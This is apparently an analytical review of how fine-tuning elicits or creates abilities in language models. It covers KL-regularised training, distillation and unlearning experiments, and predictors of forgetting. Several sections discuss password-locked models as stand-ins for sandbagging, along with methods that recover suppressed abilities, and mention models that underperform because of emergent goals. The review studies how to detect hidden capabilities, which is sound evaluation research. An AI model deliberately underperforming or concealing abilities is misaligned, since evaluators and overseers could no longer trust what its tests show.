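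If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the exponential multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). Raising the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 90% multiplies the odds by 891, which requires β ≈ 0.15. Raising it from one in a million to 90% multiplies the odds by about 9 million, which requires β ≈ 0.06. The probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same factor, so, as in the calculation above, this reaches 90% with the least drift. An answer whose old probability was zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

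The formula gives the best possible compromise, but training may not find it. The model learns from responses it samples, and if it samples 100,000, an answer with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing.

### Accessible behaviours

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base their account of elicitation on this formula. Training minimises what they call "free energy" (a term from physics), which is the average "energy" of the responses plus β times the KL divergence from the old model. In reinforcement learning, energy is the negative of reward. In supervised fine-tuning, they assign low energy to responses that are more common in the training examples than in the old model's output. In this account, both methods reweight the old distribution, so one cannot say that supervised training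 always elicits capabilities and reinforcement learning always creates them.

Taken literally, this makes all fine-tuning a form of reweighting. If the old distribution gave every response some probability, one can define energies that turn it into any new distribution. Language models give nearly every sequence of tokens some probability, including correct translations from the invented language. Li and Liu recognise that mathematical possibility is too weak a standard, so they use "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget. They call fine-tuning elicitation when it raises the probability of behaviours already in this set, and creation when it enlarges the set.

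Li and Liu include in the set of behaviours a model can reach both responses that ordinary sampling produces reliably and rare ones that appear only after many samples. Behaviours that require a chain of unlikely steps lie near the edge of this set. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. A search that checks each step before going on needs only about 100 attempts at individual steps. Li and Liu count this as creation because the search changes which solutions the model can reach, although one could object that the model could already perform every step. Behaviours to which the old model gives zero probability need new information or a different learning process.

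Two other papers show how much the budget matters. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning expands the capabilities of tool-using models through reweighting, which puts the same gain in both of Li and Liu's categories. *KARL* (2026) argues that its search agent gained new abilities because the trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen, but reweighting alone can produce that pattern. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 60%, the trained model succeeds within two attempts 84% of the time, while the original succeeds within sixteen attempts 56% of the time. With 64 attempts the original reaches 96%, so the same gain would look like creation at sixteen attempts and elicitation at 64.

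Small samples can also miss rare behavior that training later amplifies. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on strings of digits, then tested them on problems that combine the two. All three performed the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem. After identical reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 47.6% on average at the first attempt. Qu found that before this training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. At a rate of six successes in 128,000 attempts, there is about a 64% chance that all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail.

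Qu also proposes measuring whether the model can carry out the parts of a task separately. This could reveal an ability even when complete answers are too rare to sample. So far it has not predicted much, since all three models could do the parts but only one improved. Some other versions of these models scored almost zero on one operation by itself but used it correctly in longer solutions.

Li and Liu's distinction avoids the rare-input problem because it depends on whether the old model could produce the behaviour, so a lack of drift on unrelated text is irrelevant. The invented language would count as creation however little else changed. That seems right, but it means giving up reference-data divergence as a criterion.

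The distinction is less useful for hidden abilities. With 64 samples per question, the locked model has a 0.006% chance of showing a correct answer, so unlocking it would count as creation even though its makers know the ability is there. An evaluator could avoid this by letting the budget cover a search over prompts, which might find the password. Li and Liu say that accessibility is relative to the budget and has no unique estimator, and their list of budgets includes optimisation and divergence. But if a behaviour counts as accessible when a little fine-tuning brings it out, the evaluator has to define "a little", which is what the distance was supposed to do. If fine-tuning is excluded, two models with the same outputs have the same accessible behaviours, whatever their weights contain.

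## Two models with matching outputs that relearn at different speeds

Two models with almost the same outputs can differ in how quickly they learn an ability that neither one shows. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built such a pair in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a study of unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. They wanted to know whether the ability is gone once the model's outputs match those of a model that never had it.

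### Copying a model that never learned Korean

Lee and colleagues trained two language models from scratch, each with about 100 million weights. They trained one on about a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other, which they call the oracle, only on English. They then trained two students to copy the oracle's output probabilities. The converted student started from the bilingual model's weights, and the fresh student started from random weights. All four models have the same architecture.

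The students learned to copy the oracle by minimising KL(oracle‖student) on text that was half English and half Korean. The converted student therefore had to match the oracle on Korean too, which the oracle had never learned. The divergence fell nearly to zero for both students.

Lee and colleagues then trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, using about 8 million tokens. This was less than 1% of the Korean text the bilingual model had been trained on. The converted student's loss on Korean fell quickly. The fresh student's and the oracle's losses fell slowly, at roughly the same rate. A learning rate that suits one network may not suit another, so Lee and colleagues repeated the runs with ten learning rates and compared each model's best result at each point in training.

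The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, in models with about 300 million weights. The first model learned all four operations, from equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and from word problems about marbles and cookies, and got about 87% of multiplication and division problems right. The oracle learned only addition and subtraction. After both students had learned to copy the oracle, all three models were trained on multiplication and division for 500 steps. The converted student's accuracy rose much faster than the fresh student's or the oracle's.

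Even the slow models learned something, so the evidence for a latent ability is the gap between the learning curves. In comments on a LessWrong forum post about *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the paper's authors reports that the arithmetic oracle reached 50% performance under this training. An evaluator who looked only at final scores, with a pass mark below 50%, would have wrongly concluded that the oracle already had a latent arithmetic ability before the training.

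The fresh student also learned to copy the oracle, and it relearned Korean as slowly as the oracle did. Copying the oracle therefore does not in itself make a network quick to learn Korean, so the converted student's advantage must come from the weights it started with.

### Why comparing outputs cannot separate the students

Suppose the minimal-modification criterion uses a distance that depends only on outputs. Let f be the function that a model computes, and let 𝓕 be the set of all functions that its architecture can compute. The score also depends only on outputs, so the criterion becomes:

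M has capability C if there is some g in 𝓕 with D(f, g) ≤ d and S(g) ≥ s.

The weights no longer appear in the criterion, so it gives the same result for two models with the same architecture and the same outputs, which have the same f and the same 𝓕. Changing the reference data, the divergence, the budget or the pass mark would affect both models equally and so would not separate them. If the two students' outputs matched exactly, no criterion of this kind could classify only one of them as having a latent ability in Korean.

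They matched only approximately, but this makes little difference. Let m(f) be the distance from f to the nearest function that passes. If D obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then

|m(f₁) − m(f₂)| ≤ D(f₁, f₂),

because one can always go from f₂ to f₁ first and continue from there. KL divergence does not obey this inequality, but total variation does, and the average total variation is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. As an illustration, suppose each student ended with an average KL divergence of 0.0002 nats from the oracle. Each is then within √0.0001 = 0.01 of the oracle in total variation, and they are at most 0.02 apart. If the converted student needs a change of 0.60 to pass a Korean test, the fresh student needs one between 0.58 and 0.62. Only a budget in that narrow band could separate them, and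 it might favour the wrong one.

The students differ in how they respond to training. Gradient descent computes each step from the weights, so the same Korean sentences push the two networks towards different functions. The LessWrong post calls this a case of "path-dependent inductive biases". The criterion could account for this difference by counting how many steps of a fixed training procedure a model needs before it passes. It would then distinguish the students, but it would no longer measure the distance between two functions, and the result would depend on the training data and the learning rate.

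### Symmetry and equality of outputs

As first stated, the invariance test requires a distance to give the same result after any change of weights that leaves every output the same. If the students' outputs matched exactly, replacing one student with the other would be such a change, so a distance that distinguished between them would fail the test. But the rescaling objection supports only a weaker version of the test.

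Rescaling and reordering neurons are symmetries of the architecture. A symmetry T leaves the outputs the same for every setting of the weights:

f(x, Tθ) = f(x, θ) for all x and all θ.

Equality of outputs involves only two particular settings, θ₁ and θ₂, and means that f(x, θ₁) = f(x, θ₂) for all x. Any two settings related by a symmetry have equal outputs, but settings can also have equal outputs without being related by one.

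Two small networks, A and B, each have three inputs and two hidden relu neurons. In both, neuron 1 responds to x₁ and has an output weight of 1, while neuron 2 has an output weight of 0 and so contributes nothing. Neuron 2 responds to x₂ in A and to x₃ in B. Both networks compute relu(x₁) on every input.

Now suppose the target task is to compute relu(x₁) + relu(x₂). Network A already has a neuron that detects x₂, so raising that neuron's output weight from 0 to 1 is enough. In network B, neuron 2 must stop responding to x₃, start responding to x₂, and gain an output weight. The first gradient step can start raising the x₂ neuron's output weight in A, but it can't start building the missing connection to x₂ in B, because the gradient for that connection is multiplied by neuron 2's output weight, which is zero.

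Rescaling neurons by positive factors or reordering them cannot turn A into B, because neither changes which input a neuron responds to. Making neuron 2 respond to x₃ instead of x₂ leaves A's outputs unchanged only because that neuron's output weight is zero. If the weight were 1, the same change would alter the outputs, so it is not a symmetry.

Here is how three measures treat A and B, together with the balanced and lopsided networks from the discussion of rescaling:

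| Measure of change | Same result for the balanced and lopsided networks? | Separates A from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between weights | No | Yes |
| Number of weights changed | Yes | Yes |
| Distance between outputs | Yes | No |

A has 1 changed weight and B has 3, and rescaling or reordering their neurons doesn't alter these counts. A distance can therefore meet the rescaling objection and still distinguish some models with identical outputs. Requiring a distance to treat all such models as the same needs a separate argument, such as the view that a model's capabilities depend only on its input-output behaviour.

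The same could hold for the two students, unless a symmetry relates them. The difference in relearning speed does not quite rule out a symmetry, because rescaling a network can change how fast it relearns. But the students started from unrelated weights, so it is extremely unlikely that the 100 million weights in one ended up as a rescaled and reordered copy of those in the other.

Lee and colleagues measured how fast the students relearned, but not how far either was from the nearest model that knows Korean. Their experiment therefore shows a difference that output distance cannot detect, but it does not establish that any particular weight-space distance would rank the students correctly.

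### Password-locked models

The password-locked models mentioned earlier are a second case. Greenblatt and colleagues made them by training a strong model to give a strong model's answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent or wrong. In the mathematics experiments, a model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion.

They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On coding, mathematics and critiquing faulty code, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The exception was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, which needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single letter gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier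 to memorise. Even so, 500 four-option answers contain at most 1,000 bits, which is far too little to teach a model law, medicine and physics.

Two other results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning taught these abilities from nothing. First, demonstrations from one area of mathematics, such as algebra, restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. Second, the weak models had already trained on the strong model's answers. In mathematics, the weak model was still weak after training on answers to about 1,250 problems, whereas a few demonstrations unlocked the locked model. This comparison is imperfect because the weak model was also smaller.

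In one variant, the locked model learned to output the same random distribution over tokens for every question asked without the password, so those outputs contained no trace of the ability. Fine-tuning on demonstrations still unlocked it, with only slightly more data than before. Reinforcement learning failed because the model's own samples included no good answers to reward. Measured by target-task divergence, this locked model would seem extremely far from the ability, even though a few examples were enough to restore it.

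The argument about equal outputs does not strictly apply to password-locked models. The locked model and the weak model behave alike on ordinary prompts but differ when the password is present, and their architectures often differ too. An output distance could detect the hidden ability if the reference data included the password, but an evaluator who does not know the password would have to guess it, which is hard. Greenblatt and colleagues tried paraphrases, worked examples in the prompt and two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training), and only text very close to the password unlocked the ability.

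More recent studies have recovered abilities from password-locked models without fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that writing the opening of the model's response for it partially recovers the suppressed ability, with no demonstrations and no password. An evaluator could plausibly try such inputs, so a locked model's outputs can reveal the ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested eleven password-locked models on multiple-choice questions. Its method, which the title claims matches fine-tuning, changes the models' internal activations (the values passing between layers) using about 40 pairs of honest and underperforming runs. The honest runs use the password, so the method confirms that the ability is inside the model but is less useful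 for finding unknown abilities.

Password-locked models may also be unusually easy cases. Their makers trained the hidden behaviour directly, and Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this could make it more "salient" than abilities that models hide for other reasons. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of reasoning about their situation.

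### Could small differences in the outputs explain the result?

Since the students only approximately matched the oracle, the converted student's outputs might still contain traces of Korean. Lee and colleagues also matched the language models only on English and Korean text, so the students might have differed more on other inputs, such as Japanese or computer code.

Some models do contain traces of this kind. Lee and colleagues give an example in the comments on their LessWrong post. A model might know that a company has data centres in two towns. In a sentence about the first town, it may also give a high probability to the second, and a student that copies those probabilities learns about both. They also describe suppressing a small model's ability to tell stories about trees and training another small model to copy the result. The copy was still vulnerable to relearning, although it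 would not have been if they had removed those stories from the training data instead.

In Lee and colleagues' main experiments, however, copying a model's outputs usually did not transfer its hidden ability. They suppressed Korean, or multiplication and division, with three standard unlearning methods, then trained randomly initialized networks to copy the suppressed models. One method raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 nats per token, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The copies generally relearned more slowly than the suppressed models, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models that had never seen the material. The main exception involved a method that had suppressed arithmetic poorly, and its copy relearned quickly.

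This evidence makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that traces in the outputs explain the converted student's speed. The decisive check would be to train another fresh network to copy the converted student. If that network also relearned Korean quickly, the outputs must have carried the ability. Even then, an evaluator would need something other than an average distance to detect the traces, because two models whose outputs are nearly the same on average are nearly the same distance from any other model. The argument also does not depend on imperfect copying, since networks A and B agree exactly on every input.

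### A hidden ability or a good starting point?

A more difficult objection is that fast relearning may show only that a model has a useful starting point. A Japanese speaker who knows no Korean would probably learn Korean grammar faster than someone who speaks only English. The converted student may likewise have kept general features that help with Korean, such as a way of representing its characters, without keeping the language itself. It had also had more training overall than the fresh student, which might explain some of its advantage.

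The experiment compared only the oracle and the two students, so it cannot separate these explanations. A student converted from a model of English and Japanese would be a useful addition. If it learned Korean as fast as the original converted student, much of the advantage would depend little on knowing Korean. If it learned as slowly as the fresh student, the case for a specific hidden ability would be much stronger.

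The paper's first author takes the stronger view in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, where he writes that the converted student started from weights that "already encoded the capability". He thinks unlearning mostly disconnects an ability from the outputs, and that further training can reconnect the existing structure more easily than it can build a new one. Networks A and B illustrate how this could work. He says the unlearning literature consistently supports the assumption, but he has no formal argument for why it must be true.

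Relearning speed can also vary between models that all have the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this with small networks that apply a sequence of simple functions to a list of numbers. They locked the networks by training them to give good answers with a password and bad ones without it. They locked some from the start of training and others only after they had learned to do the task well. The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, and among the others, those locked with more data were harder to unlock. A slower network could have the ability just as much as a faster one, so a threshold on relearning speed might wrongly classify it as lacking the ability.

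The two kinds of experiment have opposite weaknesses. A password-locked model clearly has the ability, because the password brings it out, but that response to the password also means the model does not compute the same function as the weak model it imitates. The two students' outputs are nearly the same, but no prompt can establish whether one of them still knows Korean. A better experiment could not avoid this trade-off entirely, because any prompt that showed an ability in only one model would also be an input on which their outputs differed. If two models agree on every input, evidence that only one has a latent ability has to come from their weights, their training history or how they respond to further training.

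Anyone who downloads the converted student can restore its Korean with less training than the fresh student would need, and the minimal-modification criterion was meant to help identify models like that. Someone who thinks capability consists only of input-output behaviour can accept all of this and still say that neither student knows Korean.

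## Predicting what fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning often damages abilities unrelated to its purpose, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a language model fine-tuned on news articles may then solve fewer maths problems. Forgetting allows a cleaner comparison of the two distances than latent abilities do, because nobody has to settle which abilities the model has but doesn't show. Researchers can fine-tune many copies of a model, measure how far each copy moved in weight space and in function space, and see which distance better predicts how much its scores fall on tasks it could already do.

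The choice of distance matters because a network's weights and outputs do not always move together. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording trained an image network from three random starting points on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and compared snapshots taken after each pass through the data. The three networks started far apart in weight space and moved further apart, but in function space they started at almost the same point, followed nearly the same path at first, and separated only late in training.

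Even within one training run, the two distances were loosely related. A weight change of a given length altered the outputs more early in training than later. For most of the run, the passes that moved the weights further tended to move the outputs less. But the total distance from the starting point grew in both spaces together, though not at a constant rate. This is somewhat reassuring for the minimal-modification criterion, which compares only the start and the end.

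Benjamin and colleagues also used function-space distance to prevent forgetting. Their network learned to recognise handwritten digits in eight versions, one after another, each with the pixels shuffled in a different order. They stored 1,024 old images along with the network's outputs on them, and penalised any change in those outputs. This worked better than retraining on the same images. It also beat elastic weight consolidation, a weight-space method that adds the penalty

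(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)²,

where Fᵢ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight i, computed on the old task, and λ sets the strength. But it did not beat synaptic intelligence, which also penalises weight changes according to how much each weight matters. Weight-space penalties can therefore protect old abilities well when they treat weights unequally.

### Editing single facts

Fact editing tries to change one thing a model says and leave everything else alone. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, give the example of a model that names Eliud Kipchoge as the marathon record holder and needs updating when somebody runs faster. Ideally, they would train on the changed facts while keeping the average increase in loss on all the unchanged facts below some limit δ. Checking every unchanged fact during training is expensive, so they used a cheaper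 limit on the weights:

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ δ.

The maximum norm, which limits how far any single weight can move, gave more stable results than the Euclidean norm.

The limit greatly reduced forgetting. A 110-million-weight version of the language model BERT answered 50.5% of the test questions correctly before editing. After its last block was trained on 32 changed facts with no limit, it scored 82.5% on those facts but only 1.1% on the unchanged ones. With the limit, it scored 77.8% on the changed facts and 43.4% on the unchanged ones. However, Zhu and colleagues chose δ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best average of the two accuracies, so they still had to measure the model's behaviour to learn what counted as a small weight change.

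De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, compared a weight limit with an output limit directly. They trained a second network, the editor, which reads a fact and predicts the weight change that will install it. The editor learns to make the new answer likely while keeping a constraint C below a margin m. They tried two constraints:

C_KL = Σ KL(p(·|x′, θ) ‖ p(·|x′, θ′)), summed over other inputs x′,

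C_L2 = (Σ |θᵢ − θ′ᵢ|²)^(1/2), summed over the weights.

The tasks were judging claims true or false and answering questions. De Cao and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning and Zhu and colleagues' method with the maximum norm:

| Method | Successful edits, claims | Other answers kept, claims | Successful edits, questions | Other answers kept, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor with Euclidean limit | 99.10% | 45.10% | 99.10% | 46.66% |
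| Editor with KL limit | 98.80% | 98.14% | 94.65% | 98.73% |
| Fine-tuning all layers, no limit | 100.0% | 86.95% | 100.0% | 67.55% |
| Fine-tuning all layers, maximum-norm limit | 100.0% | 94.07% | 80.65% | 95.56% |

With the Euclidean limit, the editor preserved fewer of the true-or-false answers than random guessing would have. De Cao and colleagues attribute this to networks being nonlinear, so that a minimal change in the weights may produce completely different outputs on many inputs.

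The last row of the table complicates that explanation, because norm-limited fine-tuning kept about 95% of the other answers, though a fifth of its edits to the question-answering model failed. Fine-tuning takes small steps from the original weights and stops once the answer has changed. The editor instead makes a single predicted change, and under the Euclidean limit its training includes no information about which other answers to protect. So the 45% seems to reflect a poor match between the Euclidean limit and the editor rather than a failure of weight limits in general.

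Later fact-editing methods mostly adopted the output limit. Both *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) and *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) penalise KL divergence on unrelated inputs. Choosing the weight change with the Fisher metric also helps. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared equally effective edits to GPT-2-XL. KL divergence on unrelated prompts was 0.872 for steps based on the Fisher metric, 3.700 for Euclidean steps and 1.217 for steps that used the gradient without rescaling it.

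### When output change is forgetting

It is not surprising that an output limit on old inputs protects old answers, because under certain conditions the output change on old data and the amount of forgetting are the same number. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows this for the squared loss ½(f − y)², where f is the network's output and y the right answer. If fine-tuning changes the output by Δf, expanding the square gives

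increase in loss = average of Δf · (f − y) + ½ · average of (Δf)²,

with both averages taken over the old task's data. If the original network fitted the old task perfectly, f − y is zero and the first term vanishes. Forgetting then equals half the average squared change in the outputs. This holds for any architecture and any way of training, since it uses only the outputs.

Language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, for which the matching quantity is KL(old‖new). If answers occur with exactly the probabilities P that the old model gives them, the old model's average loss is −Σ P ln P. A new model that gives probabilities Q has an average loss of −Σ P ln Q. The increase is Σ P ln(P/Q), which is KL(P‖Q).

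The amount of output change and the amount of forgetting can differ when the old model was imperfect. If the right answer is 1 and fine-tuning moves the output from 0.5 to 1, half the squared output change is 0.125, but the loss falls from 0.125 to zero, so the model has improved instead of forgetting. Accuracy can also stay the same while the outputs change.

De Cao and colleagues counted how many predictions stayed the same, including wrong ones, which is even closer to measuring output change directly. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that limiting the change in weights can fail to limit the change in outputs, but it provides little evidence about what causes forgetting.

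Störk also derives a weight-space version. If only the last layer trains, so that the features φ(x) feeding into it stay fixed, forgetting is ½ΔᵀΣΔ, where Δ is the weight change and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the old data. This has the same form as the Fisher approximation to KL divergence. In deep networks whose features also changed, the weight-space formula's correlation with actual forgetting fell to about 0.4, while the output-based formula remained exact to within rounding error.

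Nobody can assemble data on everything a general-purpose language model could do before fine-tuning. A practical predictor of forgetting would therefore have to use data that the person doing the fine-tuning already has, namely the data for the new task.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that forgetting can be predicted from the average KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the *new* task's inputs, which the earlier discussion of output limits called target-task divergence. Unlike the link between forgetting and KL divergence on old inputs, this relationship is not true by definition, so it is an empirical finding if it holds.

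Shenfeld and colleagues began by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In three experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-weight language model, on maths questions, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-weight model that controls a simulated robot, to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

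Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping old abilities. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than supervised models with the same score on the new task. The gap was widest in maths, where even a small gain from supervised training came with a sharp loss elsewhere. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off when given supervised training on the chemistry task.

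Finding the cause required far more runs than was practical with these models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version. They first trained a network with about half a million weights on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

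This task has many equally good solutions at very different distances from the original network. Suppose that, for some image of a 4, the original network assigns 18% probability to each even label and 2% to each odd one. One solution raises every even label to 19.8% and lowers every odd one to 0.2%. Another assigns 95% to the label 0, 1% to each of the other even labels and 0.2% to each odd one. Both give an even label 99% of the time, but KL(old‖new) is 0.14 nats for the first and 2.01 for the second. Supervised training that labels every even digit 0 pushes the network towards the second solution, while reinforcement learning, which rewards any even label, lets it stay near the first.

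Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve for forgetting against each measure of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | Inputs used | R² |
|---|---|---|
| KL(old‖new), "forward KL" | New task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old), "reverse KL" | New task | 0.93 |
| Total variation | New task | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | New task | 0.56 |
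| Weight change, Fisher-weighted Euclidean | Old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | None | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | None | 0.34 |

The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all the weights, and the spectral norm is the most that the change to a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. The measures do not include the plain Euclidean norm.

These figures support KL divergence more than function-space distance in general, because the Euclidean distance between outputs did no better than the two best weight measures. One probable reason is that the damage occurs when the network stops giving labels it used to give. As the new network's probability for such a label falls from 1% to 0.01% and below, KL(old‖new) keeps rising, but total variation and Euclidean distance hardly change.

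The weak result for the Fisher-weighted measure is more surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task's inputs, so for small weight changes the measure should approximate how much the outputs change on old data, which is nearly the same as forgetting. The weight changes were probably too large for this local approximation to hold, which would be consistent with how poorly Störk's weight-space formula performs in deep networks.

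The number of changed weights was not a usable predictor of forgetting. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. In that format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically. The rank of the weight changes was not usable either, because every method produced changes of full rank.

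### Is KL the cause?

A correlation of this kind could arise merely because longer training increases both KL divergence and forgetting, and the toy experiment did include checkpoints from the middle of training. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the divergence deliberately. For each digit, they calculated the always-correct label distribution closest in KL to the original network's output and drew labels for supervised training from it. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also trained a second network on the outputs of one that had learned by reinforcement, and the second network matched the first one's trade-off. The algorithm therefore affected forgetting only through the distribution that the network learned.

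On the chemistry task, too, two methods that train on the model's own answers moved the model less in KL and caused less forgetting than two methods that train on answers from elsewhere. One of the first two also penalises wrong answers. Sampling from the old model and keeping only the correct answers gives the distribution with the smallest KL(new‖old) among those that are always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning moves toward this distribution when the set of possible models has a certain shape, but they acknowledge that this condition does not generally hold for neural networks. The proof also concerns reverse KL, although forward KL predicted forgetting better.

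The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues report no R² for the robot. They give figures for the rival measures only from the toy network, and these figures do not establish how much better KL predicts forgetting than weight distance does in language models. They also say they have no explanation for why larger KL shifts on the new task disrupt old knowledge.

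Störk's analysis suggests that KL divergence on the new task can predict forgetting only where training tends to disturb features that the new and old tasks share. If they share features, learning the new task will tend to disturb the old outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues saw signs of this in individual training steps. The steps that caused larger KL shifts on the digits also pointed more in the direction that raises the loss on clothing. But if the two tasks use entirely separate features, the outputs on the new task can change by any amount without affecting the old one. For example, the simulated robot in *WeightCode* learned to pick up objects without harm to its old mission.

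### A test with documents instead of tasks

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the prediction in larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of two collections of documents. The first, KUP, contains 5,000 invented news-style passages that contradict what the models had learned. The second, BioASQ, contains 3,226 biomedical documents. For each model and collection, they compared the average KL divergence per token on the training documents with the drop in instruction following and in maths:

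| Model | Documents | Correlation with drop in instruction following | Correlation with drop in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the invented news, models with larger KL shifts tended to forget more, and the correlations were mostly moderate. On the biomedical documents, larger shifts went with less forgetting in three of the four correlations.

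As Padmanabhan and colleagues note, each correlation rests on only six fine-tuned models. With six points, a correlation must be larger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these comes close. The results are therefore too weak to refute Shenfeld and colleagues or to confirm that the toy result carries over. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared models on answers to prompts, whereas here the KL divergence covers every token of a document, including many that have little to do with the new information.

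The same experiments included attempts to reduce forgetting. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the invented news:

| Training | New facts | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.46% | 80.70% | 49.85% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.90% | 65.83% | 24.47% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40.10% | 69.78% | 27.57% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.6% | 75.90% | 43.52% |
| Fine-tuning at a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3% | 76.74% | 45.24% |

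The KL penalty recovered little of what ordinary fine-tuning lost. On the same documents, Llama followed instructions slightly worse with the penalty than without it. A smaller Qwen model kept nearly all its old skills with the penalty but learned fewer new facts. If KL divergence caused forgetting in these models, penalizing it should have helped more consistently. But the penalty may have been too weak to reduce the divergence much, and Padmanabhan and colleagues do not report how much the divergence fell.

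A low learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, was more effective. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, for using low learning rates to preserve old abilities. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' own runs with Qwen, instruction following fell sharply as they raised the rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001. A better-chosen rate avoided most of the damage but also reduced what the model learned (last row of the table). Smaller steps would normally keep both the weights and the outputs closer to where they started, so this result does not favour either distance.

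A single distance also doesn't measure which abilities suffer. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it in skills such as following instructions. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth, Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, post-training had lowered the score on a set of reasoning puzzles from 56.52% to 47.37%, and fine-tuning on unrelated news raised it back to 53.88%. Fine-tuning seems to have partly undone the post-training.

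### Lost abilities and gained ones

A distance can predict forgetting without showing whether fine-tuning elicited or installed the ability the model gained. In the example with even digits, the same network reaches the same score by moving either 0.14 or 2.01 nats. The ability to recognise parity was no newer in the second case, and the larger distance comes from the arbitrary choice of labels.

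The minimal-modification criterion would use the smaller figure, but even the smallest sufficient divergence can rank the cases wrongly. Unlocking the password-locked model discussed earlier takes a larger KL divergence, in either direction, than teaching a new subject to the model that guesses among four options. If forgetting followed this divergence, unlocking would damage a model's other abilities more than teaching would. An evaluator who took such damage as a sign that fine-tuning had installed a new ability would then be wrong about both models.

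A lower benchmark score also doesn't prove that a model has lost an old ability. Shenfeld and colleagues note that a benchmark can mix real losses with superficial ones, such as answering in the wrong format. They therefore compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the original model. On a scale where 1 means the same as the original, the models scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, so supervised training had changed more than the format of the answers. But even when representations have changed, a little further training might restore the ability.

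## Predicting whether unlearned material comes back

Developers use unlearning to remove chosen material from a model, such as one person's photographs or knowledge useful for cyberattacks. A model that gives wrong answers afterwards may still relearn the material faster than a model that was never trained on it. The best evidence that weight-space distance tracks something about latent capability comes from testing whether the length of the weight change made during unlearning predicts how much of the material returns.

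### Airplane pictures that return

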